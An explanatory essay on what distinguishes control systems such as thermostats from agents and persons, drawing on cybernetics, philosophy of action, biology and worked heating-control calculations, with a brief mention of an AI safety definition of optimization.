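# What separates a thermostat from an agent: criteria for self-regulation in control systems, persons and AI

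## The question and the standard cases

Agency is the capacity to act, which a person opening a window has and a window blown open by a storm lacks. Philosophers, engineers and biologists disagree about many systems between these two cases, including thermostats, bacteria, robots and, more recently, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Biologists had long described organisms and their organs as pursuing goals, as when a falcon hunts its prey or a kidney keeps the water content of the blood steady. People began to describe machines in the same way with the rise of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things, and it became hard to say what separated machines from organisms.

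The question is what a system needs to count as regulating itself, as acting, or as a person. These may well be three different thresholds, and six cases help to distinguish them.

### Six cases

The first case is an avalanche. A layer of snow breaks loose, gathers more snow on the way down and stops where the slope flattens. Its path depends on everything it meets, but nothing in the snow works to keep it on that path. The example only illustrates the intuition that large effects and complicated movement do not make an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make the same point by comparing a grain of sand with a sponge larva in the same water. The current tosses the grain about, while the larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system, swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a coral reef to anchor. Chai and Railton call the two fundamentally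 different, even though they may move in similar patterns.

A marble in a bowl rolls back and forth, comes to rest at the bottom, and returns there if someone pushes it aside. Hardly anyone thinks the marble is aiming at the bottom, so something can reliably end up in one place without having that place as a goal.

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heater on or off. If someone opens a window, the heater runs longer. The device seems to be doing something about the cold, but the purpose seems to belong to whoever chose the setting.

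A bacterium swims towards food by changing direction as the concentration of chemicals around it changes, and it dies if it fails often enough. People who refuse to call the thermostat an agent tend to hesitate over the bacterium, because nobody set its goal and the goal looks like its own. In *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, the philosopher Dennett (2018) credits bacteria, oak trees and ants with a simple kind of autonomy. He holds that it requires sensitivity to what the surroundings offer, but nothing like consciousness.

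Another case is an animal such as a dog, which finds the kitchen door shut and goes round through the garden. The dog seems to have some picture of the house and to want something inside. It is much less clear whether it has reasons or could weigh them.

A person can do what the dog does, and can also decide that dinner will wait or that the room's temperature does not matter. This case illustrates the intuition that some agents can step back from their motives and explain themselves when asked.

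These intuitions help identify the questions, but they are a rather poor guide to the answers, because people readily see motives where there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* cites 1944 work by Heider and Simmel on how viewers explain the interaction of animated objects in terms of desires, beliefs and intentions. If moving shapes on a screen can give an impression of agency, that impression alone cannot show that a bacterium or a robot is an agent.

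### The terms

From here on, a "causal process" means a chain of events, such as an avalanche, that runs by physical law and has nothing in it that corrects its course. A control system, such as a thermostat, senses a variable, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Both obey physical law, so they must differ in how their parts work together. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) writes, "Causation and control are not the same thing", and gives ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples. A cannonball's flight is caused at every moment, but nobody steers it after the shot, whereas the pilot of a remote-controlled aircraft can still correct its course. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) use the same concept of control to explain why agency would not be undermined by determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the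 laws of nature fix everything that happens.

An agent is a system to which one can attribute actions, and not only effects. An avalanche has effects, such as burying roads, but it doesn't act. Agents also have effects they never intended. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar. According to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". Now suppose that a thermostat starts a noisy heater and the noise alerts the burglar. It is disputed whether the thermostat did anything at all.

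In this report, a person is an agent that can evaluate and change its own motives and that others can ask for its reasons. This definition follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that only persons reflect on their motivations and care about which ones they have. It differs from the legal and moral senses of the word. A newborn child, for example, is a person in law but cannot yet evaluate or change its motives, or give reasons.

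All the criteria in question are functional criteria. A functional criterion is a test of what a system does and how its parts work together, whatever its material. "Pumps blood round the body" is a functional criterion for a heart, and an artificial heart passes it. Chai and Railton give a list of this sort for agency, with seven capacities:

- representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available behaviours
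- having goals and directing resources at them
- assigning expected values to those behaviours
- selecting and starting behaviour on that basis
- planning over time and monitoring oneself
- learning from the gap between expectation and outcome
- doing all of this more or less without outside control

Each capacity comes in degrees, and together they form what Chai and Railton call a "functional kind", a cluster of capacities that enable a system to pursue a goal over time and under changing circumstances. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the dust level has these capacities only to a low degree, but in their view that is enough to give it some claim to being an agent. Nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches have only a fixed response to a stimulus, which gives them little claim to agency. A thermostat would rank slightly above the light switch because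 it directs energy at a target, though it can't plan or learn.

A functional criterion leaves open whether an artefact can meet it. Someone who believes that only living things act can still accept such a criterion, but must then name something that living things do and artefacts do not, because being made of cells is not enough.

### Three senses of self-regulation

"Self-regulation" has three senses, and much of the confusion about thermostats comes from sliding between them.

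A system may be self-regulating only in the sense that it regulates something without outside help, just as a self-closing door closes without anyone pushing it. Once someone has set the dial, a thermostat holds a bedroom at 18 degrees all night without further adjustment.

A system may also regulate its own states. The human body keeps its core temperature near 37 degrees Celsius by sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold. A laptop does something similar when it slows its processor because the chip is too hot, so self-regulation in this sense does not require life.

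Lastly, a system may regulate itself by standards it has set or accepted, like someone who gives up smoking and keeps to the decision on a bad day. It can do this with help. A smoker who asks a friend to hide his cigarettes still governs himself by his own standard.

The thermostat is self-regulating only in the sense that it works unattended. It regulates the room's temperature, but does nothing about its own wiring or its set point, the target temperature on the dial. A reader who hears that a thermostat "regulates itself" may therefore wrongly picture the smoker. The house, heater and thermostat together do form a system that regulates its own temperature, but this depends on where the observer draws the boundary, whereas an organism builds and repairs its own. Wherever the observer draws the boundary, the house still has no standard that it has accepted.

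Babcock and McShea draw a related distinction between goal-directedness and self-directedness. In their field theory, goal-directedness arises from fields outside the entity that has the goal. The gradient of food in the water would explain why the bacterium heads where it does, but would not by itself make the bacterium self-directed. Babcock and McShea argue that how much agency a system has depends on how many such structures it contains and how deeply they are nested inside it.

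Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, defines natural agency as the capacity of certain systems to act according to their own norms, and argues that cognition is a form of it. Natural agency in this sense falls somewhere between the body regulating its temperature and the smoker sticking to his resolution. A bacterium may have a norm of its own, because some conditions keep it alive and others kill it, but it never set or accepted that norm.

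### How strong a word "agent" is

In the weakest usage, an agent is anything that does something. Pickering (2023) finds this usage throughout science and technology studies and calls it the "minimal concept", a name borrowed from the philosopher Samir Okasha. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise mentions a very broad sense in which entities act on each other whenever they interact causally. In that sense, an avalanche and the road it buries are both agents.

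AI textbooks use the word "agent" a little more strictly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the field's standard textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies because it has a thermometer and a switch. David Poole and Alan Mackworth explicitly call a thermostat an agent in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their own textbook. They say it has embedded preferences, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, though it arguably does not know that these are its preferences. They add that an agent's preferences are often its designer's. Their other examples of agents include advisory programs, teams of robots and society itself.

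In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser collected ten definitions of "agent" from other researchers and found no general agreement. They also saw a problem with Russell and Norvig's definition. If receiving any input counts as sensing and producing any output counts as acting, then every computer program is an agent, and the word no longer distinguishes some programs from others.

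Their own definition of an autonomous agent requires a system to be situated in an environment and part of it. The system must sense that environment and act on it, over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions must affect what it senses later. A payroll program takes in data and prints cheques, but it is not an agent because the cheques do not normally change what it takes in next, and after each run it stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that watches a person type and corrects errors as they appear might qualify. The definition is relative to an environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is an agent in a lit room but not in a dark one.

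Franklin and Graesser accept, with some embarrassment, that their definition counts both the thermostat and the bacterium as agents ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes"). They concede that this class is probably too large to be useful without further requirements.

A thermostat can have "its own agenda" in Franklin and Graesser's sense, because they let an agenda consist of goals that another agent designed in. They even admit, as a borderline case, an agent whose single drive is to do whatever George tells him. He follows his own drive both when he consults George and when he obeys. "Own" here means only that the drive operates inside the system. Their definition does not address whether the system has the goal independently of what its makers or users want.

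Other definitions in their collection are stricter. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings require social ability, meaning that an agent interacts with other agents through some kind of language, which a thermostat does not do. Barbara Hayes-Roth requires reasoning.

Most philosophers of action use an even stricter criterion. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the standard conception, an agent is something that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for reasons. The standard theory adds that the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, must cause the movement in the right way. A thermostat has no such states, as they are usually understood. Davidson thought that only creatures with language had them, which would exclude the dog as well.

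### Which part of the disagreement is about words

To test whether the dispute is merely verbal, we can drop the word "agent" and see what the two sides still disagree about. A computer scientist and a philosopher of action can both say that the thermostat contains a sensor and a switch, that a householder chose the target, and that the device responds to cold but cannot reconsider its setting. If they agree on all that, they were disagreeing only about whether to call it an "agent". Russell and Norvig come close to saying this when they describe the notion of an agent, in a sentence that Franklin and Graesser quote, as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that sorts the world into agents and non-agents.

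One disagreement that remains after the test is whether "goal" and "preference" refer to anything inside the system. Poole and Mackworth treat purposiveness as a modelling assumption. They write that it may be right to model a drug-sniffing dog as purposive, and enough for some other application to treat a dog as part of the environment. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has the right internal states with the right contents, whatever model an observer finds useful. These positions conflict even if nobody uses the word "agent". Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, belongs to this dispute.

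Another question is whether a thermostat and a person differ in degree or in kind. *Agency* (2024), a psychology paper, represents action as nested control systems in which higher ones determine the goals of lower ones, ranging from clearly deterministic reflexes to clearly volitional behaviour. If that is right, a person contains many thermostat-like systems in a particular arrangement. Some philosophers of action would accept this. Grigore (2022) reports in *Explaining Actions* that the philosopher Arthur Collins describes actions as compensations for a purpose not yet accomplished, much like the corrections a thermostat or a helmsman makes.

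The graded view handles the larva and the bacterium better than the standard theory, which leaves them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the standard theory can be kept despite these cases if it is read as an account of one important kind of agency, the intentional kind, and simpler kinds are allowed. That seems sensible, and it changes little in the theory. But a continuous scale can still have an important threshold, just as water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature.

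### What depends on the answer

Where the line falls determines which explanations fit a system. We explain an avalanche by the slope, the layers of snow and whatever set it off, because an avalanche isn't for anything. We can sensibly ask what a thermostat's behaviour is for, and if we know the setting, we can predict that the heater will come on whether the cold comes from an open window or a change in the weather, without tracing the mechanism. We can also ask a person for reasons and dispute them. Chai and Railton base their case for the larva and the vacuum cleaner on the claim that the behaviour of each is best explained as organised around accomplishing a task.

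Biologists disagree about how much such explanations add. *Biological Agency* (2023) describes the neo-Darwinian view as holding that there is no compelling reason to see agency as more than a collection of adaptive behaviours, but argues that biologists can study it as a real biological phenomenon, like immunity or metabolism, without threatening evolutionary theory. Critics of the agency perspective answer that physiology and natural selection already explain these behaviours.

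This distinction also affects whom we hold responsible. We don't blame an avalanche for burying a road, but we may blame a skier who set it off by crossing a closed slope. If a thermostat fails and the pipes freeze, we complain to the installer. Why Evolution Is True's *Free will and moral responsibility* (2018) quotes a debate between Dennett and the philosopher Gregg Caruso, in which Dennett says it is appropriate to hold a person responsible once they have become an "autonomous, self-controlling agent", even though they were not responsible for becoming one.

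Driverless taxis fit neither pattern well. The passenger chooses the destination but cannot specify every manoeuvre, and the vehicle has to brake in a fraction of a second, too quickly to consult anyone. Chai and Railton use this example to show that the more autonomy a system has, the less control people have over it. If the taxi hits a cyclist, the passenger hardly seems to blame for a decision made in the braking system, and it is not obvious that a vehicle is something one can blame.

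## What a thermostat does that an avalanche does not

A thermostat, unlike an avalanche, has a feedback loop that counteracts change. Much of the philosophical dispute about purpose in machines depends on what that loop consists of.

### The parts of the loop

The sensor is the part whose state varies with the temperature, such as a metal strip that bends as it warms. The comparison determines whether the reading is above or below the set point on the dial and, in more elaborate devices, by how much. An old mechanical thermostat has no separate part for the comparison. The strip touches an electrical contact when cool enough, and turning the dial moves the contact. The effector is the part that acts on the room, here the heater. Disturbances are outside influences that would push the temperature off target if nothing opposed them, such as an open window, a cold night or a room full of guests.

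These parts form a loop because the heater warms the air around the sensor, which changes the next reading. The feedback is negative because the response opposes the deviation, as when a room that is too cold gets more heat. The thermostat responds to a fall in temperature whatever the cause, so it doesn't have to detect an open window, and it can cope with disturbances its designer never thought of.

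Strictly speaking, the loop controls the sensor's reading, not the room's temperature. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the heater switches off early and the room gets cold, even though the loop is working correctly. Yin makes a similar claim about organisms in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, arguing that they are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs.

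### The avalanche and the marble

An avalanche also feeds back on itself, because moving snow loosens more snow, and the larger mass loosens more still. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls this positive feedback and gives an electrical amplifier as an example. Positive feedback adds to the input, while negative feedback corrects it.

In a simple model of an avalanche, the mass m of moving snow grows at a rate proportional to itself, dm/dt = a·m with a positive. The mass doubles at regular intervals until the slope flattens or the loose snow runs out, which limits the growth but isn't a target. If a rock splits the flow in two, nothing brings the halves back together. For a heater that responds in proportion to the cold, let e be the difference between the room's temperature and the temperature at which it settles. Then de/dt = −b·e with b positive,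 and the minus sign makes the deviation shrink, whereas the avalanche's mass grows.

If negative feedback means only that deviations shrink, it distinguishes a thermostat from an avalanche but not from a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom after a push.

The marble's position on the slope directly produces the force that restores it, and the initial push supplies the energy for its return. Nothing senses where the marble is or compares that with where it should be. In the thermostat, by contrast, a tiny movement of a metal strip releases thousands of watts from a separate supply. It is much harder to say why this difference should matter to whether a system has a purpose.

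### One room, four ways of heating it

A small calculation makes the comparison more exact. Suppose that the temperature T of a room obeys

C dT/dt = P − k(T − T_out)

where P is the heater's power, T_out is the temperature outside, and C is the energy it takes to warm the room by one degree. The constant k measures how quickly heat escapes. Let it be 100 watts for each degree of difference between inside and outside. The room settles when heat enters as fast as it leaves, which gives T = T_out + P/k. C has dropped out, because it affects how fast the room settles but not where.

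A heater with a fixed output of 2,000 W might keep a room 20 degrees warmer than the outside, so that the room is at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 10 °C when it is −10 °C. The room has no thermostat, but it recovers from a brief draught because a colder room loses less heat. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, describes a similar case of a bathtub with the tap running and the plug out. The depth settles where the outflow equals the inflow, because deeper water drains faster. Both recover from a brief disturbance, but a lasting one moves them to a new temperature or depth.

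Suppose the fixed heater is replaced by a 4,000 W heater with an on–off thermostat that switches it on slightly below 20 °C and off slightly above. At 0 °C outside, a room at 20 °C loses 2,000 W. It gains a net 2,000 W while the heater is on and loses 2,000 W while it is off, so the heater runs half the time. At −10 °C the loss is 3,000 W. The room then warms a third as fast as it cools, so the heater runs 75% of the time. In both cases the temperature stays at about 20 °C. At −20 °C the heater has to run continuously, and in any colder weather the room cools below 20 °C whatever the thermostat does.

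Many controllers vary the power instead of switching it on and off. Under proportional control, the heater's power is proportional to the deviation from the target, for example P = 400(20 − T). At 0 °C outside, heat in equals heat out when 400(20 − T) = 100T, so the room settles at 16 °C. At −10 °C outside, it settles at 14 °C. The room stays below its 20 °C target because the heater runs only when there is a deviation. At exactly 20 °C the formula gives no heat, but holding the room at that temperature takes 2,000 W when it is 0 °C outside. A stronger response reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With 3,900 in place of 400, the room settles at 19.5 °C and 19.25 °C in the same two conditions.

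Integral control removes the error by adding a term that accumulates past deviations:

P = 400(20 − T) + K ∫(20 − T) dt

with K a positive constant. As long as the room is below 20 °C, the running total grows and the heat grows with it. When the room is above 20 °C, the total shrinks. It stops changing only when the temperature is exactly 20 °C, and by then the accumulated term alone supplies the 2,000 or 3,000 W that the room needs.

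| Heating | Room when it is 0 °C outside | Room when it is −10 °C outside | Average power in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed heater | 20 °C | 10 °C | 2,000 W, 2,000 W |
| On–off thermostat | about 20 °C | about 20 °C | 2,000 W, 3,000 W |
| Proportional control | 16 °C | 14 °C | 1,600 W, 2,400 W |
| Proportional plus integral | 20 °C | 20 °C | 2,000 W, 3,000 W |

### Governors and the reality of set points

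Weinberger uses the difference between proportional and integral control to correct a common account of the Watt governor, which regulated steam engines. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Weinberger points out that, according to the equations in textbooks, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed as the load rises, although those textbooks and philosophers often say that the governor keeps the speed constant.

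The governor cannot bring the engine back to its old speed when the load increases. Suppose a mill connects another loom to the engine. The engine now needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open. The arms must then hang lower, so the engine must turn more slowly. If the engine returned to its old speed, the arms would return to their old angle and the engine would get its old supply of steam, which is too little. The governor is a proportional controller, like the one that left our room at 16 °C. The type of controller that can hold a speed exactly, now used for cruise control in cars, came only in the 1920s.

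This matters to a dispute about whether a set point is part of the system or only a convenient way to describe it. Weinberger argues that nothing inside the governor corresponds to its "desired" speed. In our room, for example, an engineer could improve the proportional heater by adding a constant 2,000 W, so that P = 2,000 + 400(20 − T). The room then settles at exactly 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, but at 18 °C when it is −10 °C. The same formula can be written as P = 400(25 − T), so we can describe the heater equally well as having a set point of 20 °C and a constant supply, or a set point of 25 °C and no constant supply. Integral control doesn't leave this choice open, because the running total stops changing only at 20 °C, whatever the weather, and so the mechanism itself determines the set point. Weinberger concludes that integral controllers have a set point in a sense in which proportional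 ones do not.

The argument is convincing for the governor, but it doesn't show that a system lacks a set point whenever it fails to reach one. A digital controller might store the number 20, subtract each reading from it, and heat in proportion to the result. It would have a set point that the room never reaches. An ordinary on–off thermostat has a set point too, because the temperature at which its strip meets the contact is a physical fact about it. This establishes only where the contact is, and a later section discusses who put it there.

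In the body, too, a quantity that stays roughly constant is not necessarily what the system is for. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1929 for the way organisms keep their internal conditions stable. He chose the prefix "homeo-" (similar) over "homo-" (same) because he knew that these conditions vary. Blood pressure and body temperature, for example, change with sleep and exertion. Some physiologists therefore prefer the term "allostasis", in which the body adjusts such quantities to the demands it is about to face, as when insulin rises before a meal. Weinberger thinks that even the governor is closer to allostasis than to the usual picture of homeostasis, because its useful work is to match the supply of steam to the load. The speed has to vary for this to happen, so holding it fixed by force would disable the governor.

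### The cybernetic definition of purpose

In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose in terms of feedback. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device meant to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between a present state and a goal.

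The paper defines "teleological" behaviour by narrowing a broad class in steps. Behaviour is any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for it, unlike the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing has a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal guides the movement. "Teleology" is the old word for explanation by ends or purposes.

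For Rosenblueth and colleagues, a clock's behaviour is not purposeful, because its hands aren't heading for any final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. A gun can hit a target but can also be fired at random, so hitting targets is not intrinsic to how it works. A torpedo that seeks its target is intrinsically purposeful. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful without being teleological, because it is too quick for any signal from the frog to correct it on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues are not quite consistent, since they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they use "feedback" in two senses, for a signal that only starts the movement and for one that keeps correcting it.

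The paper also describes how feedback fails. A machine that overshoots a moving light and then corrects too strongly will swing further to each side until it loses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand shakes more and more on the way. They therefore suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This made their definition more than a verbal proposal, because it connected purpose to a mechanism that can break down in a recognisable way.

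It also removed the old worry that explaining a movement by its goal makes a future event cause a present one. The deviation that guides the torpedo exists now, and so do the sensor and the rudder. Purpose in this sense is therefore compatible with ordinary physics and with determinism.

The definition gives sensible results for the standard cases. The thermostat counts as purposeful, but the avalanche doesn't because its feedback is positive. The definition excludes the marble, the pendulum and a river running to the sea at an earlier step, because they are passive and get their energy from a push or from gravity. Oddly, though, the paper defines feedback "behavioristically". As Nahas stresses, it looks only at inputs and outputs, and deliberately omits how a thing works inside. Yet the thermostat differed from the marble because it contains a sensor and a comparison.

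### The dispute with Taylor

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked nearly every step of the 1943 paper's argument. He objected that some of its definitions are too broad. Under them, a perfectly static object shows "behaviour" if other things move around it, so a boulder behaves whenever a car drives past. The boulder still isn't purposeful, because it supplies no energy. His objection about goals is more serious. The 1943 paper uses "correlation" for the relation in which a goal consists but doesn't define the word, and in ordinary usage almost any two things are correlated in some way. An avalanche at rest, for example, stands in a definite relation to the valley floor. Taylor also argued that it is difficult to identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in the purposes of people.

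According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), he also held that talk of purpose was superfluous because ordinary causes already explained everything the cyberneticians described. This seems to me the weaker charge. There is a complete physical account of why the heater came on at nine last night, but it covers only that evening. The feedback description also covers how the thermostat would have responded to disturbances that never happened.

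A more serious difficulty is that a goal can be absent or impossible. On the 1943 account, signals from the goal guide the behaviour, but no signals can come from something that isn't there. People search their homes for keys they lost in the street, and for centuries mathematicians tried to square the circle with ruler and compass, which cannot be done. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. The salmon's journey still has a goal, and Okasha thinks this undermines any definition in terms of feedback alone.

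A defender of feedback can answer part of this. A thermostat with a broken heater is still set to 20 °C, even if the room never gets there, because it measures deviation from the dial setting, not from an actual room at that temperature. "Signals from the goal" was therefore a poor description of how such a device works. But this answer makes the goal an internal state with which the system compares its readings, and so abandons the attempt to define purpose from the outside. Okasha recommends doing this, saying that we should drop the "behaviorist pretence" and look for an inner state that represents the goal. A later section covers internal models.

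Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Their best argument was an example in which a car follows a man down a road, plainly in order to run him over. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human being or a mechanism with the right sensors and controls. If we call the pursuit purposeful when a person steers, we need a reason not to call it purposeful when a machine makes the same turns.

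That is a good challenge, but it concerns only the car's behaviour. A human driver could have had second thoughts, or mistaken the man for somebody else, and it is hard to describe either without mentioning what the driver believed and wanted. In his rejoinder, Taylor explained purpose in terms of belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man who sits on a chair that then collapses counts as having believed it would hold him, even though he had never thought about it.

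The reply also gave up a valuable requirement, that purposeful behaviour be active. Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener now allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. If a weighted wheel that tends to stop in one place has a purpose, it is hard to see why the marble would not.

### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers such as R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to identify goal-directed systems by their patterns of behaviour. Nagel named two features, persistence and plasticity. Behaviour is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to keep it from the goal, and plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. The dog that goes round through the garden shows both. So does Nagel's example of the body regulating water in the blood. When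 the water content moves far from about 90%, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

A marble in a bowl also shows plasticity and persistence, since it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns when something deflects it. A pendulum with some friction comes to rest at its lowest point from any starting angle, and does so again after a gust of wind. A river reaches the sea from many springs and by many routes, and if a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over or flows around. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel himself conceded that persistence and plasticity alone would make nearly every process goal-directed.

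His remedy was to require that the variables governing the system be independent. In an ordinary pendulum, a law of nature makes the restoring force depend on the displacement, so the two cannot vary separately. Bedau finds a counterexample or a drawback for each reading of this requirement. If it is enough that two independent variables affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature has a goal. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum is excluded, but so are the kidneys and muscles, since each responds separately to the blood. If deflecting and restoring forces must be independent, almost every working control system fails, because such systems work by balancing those forces.

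Nagel then allowed for the balance that the system itself brings about, using the Watt governor as his example. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can go with any position of the arms. The connection between them comes from how someone built the machine, not from laws of nature alone. This helps explain what makes the governor special, but Bedau answers that bowls have a structure too. If the bowl is shattered, the marble no longer returns. It also stops returning if someone lifts it out of an intact bowl.

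The marble's simplicity is evidently not the only reason it lacks a goal. Bedau describes a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, with a steel bob on a rubber band above an electromagnet. He then complicates it further, until the length of the rubber band depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, but the pendulum still has no goal.

Bedau suggests that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is built like a marble in a bowl. The physics is the same, but the marble's movement now helps the animal stay upright, and we readily say that it serves a goal. If he is right, we cannot tell whether a system has a goal by studying the loop alone. But a thermostat that keeps heating an abandoned house benefits nobody, and it would be strange if it had stopped being goal-directed when the owners moved out.

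### Flint's optimizing systems

A more recent version of the idea comes from AI safety research, where people want to know whether an AI system is steering the world towards some outcome. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from any of a much larger set, even if something perturbs it along the way. The larger set is the "basin of attraction", a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry compares it to a drainage basin, in which all the surface water flows towards the lowest point.

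This definition is close to persistence and plasticity, with two changes. Flint treats the optimizer and what it works on as one closed system, so the definition applies to a whole building site, including the builders, and not to the builders alone. The definition also makes robustness a matter of degree, which depends on how large the basin is and which perturbations the system survives. In our example, the heated room leaves its basin if the outside temperature stays below −20 °C.

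Flint more or less accepts a marble rolling downhill as a case of optimization. *The ground of optimization* gives the example of a ball that rolls to the centre of a valley from anywhere inside it, and uses a ball outside the rim to show where a basin ends. A pendulum with friction qualifies for the same reason, and so does a river in its drainage basin. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that most definitions of this kind include such cases, and observes that people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive, which a marble rolling downhill is not.

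This may not be a defect for Flint's purposes, since someone worried about a powerful process that is hard to divert has little reason to care whether it "really" has a goal. But we cannot then use the definition to tell which systems act. Because it treats the system as a whole, it is not meant to identify which part does the optimizing.

We can make a finer test than Nagel's by specifying the perturbations. After a brief draught, the room with the fixed heater and the room with the thermostat both soon return to their usual temperature. A lasting frost cools the first to 10 °C but leaves the second at about 20 °C. The marble is like the room with the fixed heater, because a steady wind holds it partway up the side of the bowl for as long as the wind blows. Yet the governor also lets the speed drop a little under a lasting load, so this test sorts systems by how well they regulate, not by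 whether they have a purpose.

### Moving the dial

A small turn of a thermostat's dial moves the room from 20 to 18 °C without changing the walls, the heater or the weather, whereas giving the marble a new resting place requires moving or reshaping the bowl. The thermostat's target depends on one small part that can vary independently of what it helps to control, and a small signal controls when a large, separate supply of energy is used. The governor has at least the signal and the separate supply. These features belong to the system and do not depend on our interest in it, although Bedau would rightly say that they do not amount to a goal. Neither the avalanche nor the river has anything like them.

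Experiments on the loop can also show which variable it holds constant. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. Experimenters can use artificial light to show that the plankton keep the brightness around them roughly constant. Wright thought this behaviour served to secure a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that it helps the plankton avoid predators. The light experiment does not show which function the behaviour serves.

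Placing a lamp beside the thermostat is an experiment of the same kind. It shows that the device controls the temperature of a metal strip, although the householder wanted a warm room. We could call this a mistake by the thermostat, as if it believed the room was warm, or we could say only that the strip is hot.

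## Whether a thermostat has beliefs and goals

A candle under a thermostat switches the heater off. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought it quite proper to tell a child that the candle fools the thermostat into thinking the room is too hot. The philosopher John Searle thought this was a metaphor, and that any theory that takes it literally is false. The dispute matters because the standard theory of action explains actions by beliefs and desires. If a thermostat has even a few of these, it is much closer to acting than the marble is.

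### McCarthy's proposal

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argues that ascribing beliefs, wants or other mental qualities to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it. McCarthy adds that such ascriptions are perhaps never logically required, even for people.

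McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. The thermostat doesn't need the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language. McCarthy also considers ascribing to it one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He isn't sure which version is better, though the second makes it easier to describe a faulty thermometer.

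To keep such ascriptions from being arbitrary, McCarthy lists criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs at once. The set should include the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it, be as consistent as possible, and change in a reasonable way as information comes in. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain the behaviour, so we ascribe none to a stone. The thermostat does no reasoning, but its few beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that suits its goal.

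McCarthy compares attributing beliefs to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker looks for a system that turns the coded text into a plausible message, and almost never finds two different solutions unless the text is very short. A thermostat's behaviour provides similarly little evidence, which may be why two sets of beliefs fit it about equally well.

McCarthy admits that ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat has only a modest benefit, and that he does it partly to provoke. He found it more useful when the upstairs of his own house became too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A valve had stuck, so the controller could not shut off the hot water. Still, asking the two questions helped him decide where to look, and he could ask them without knowing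 the wiring. He saw no reason to say that the system knew its attempt had failed, since it could neither report the failure nor adapt to it.

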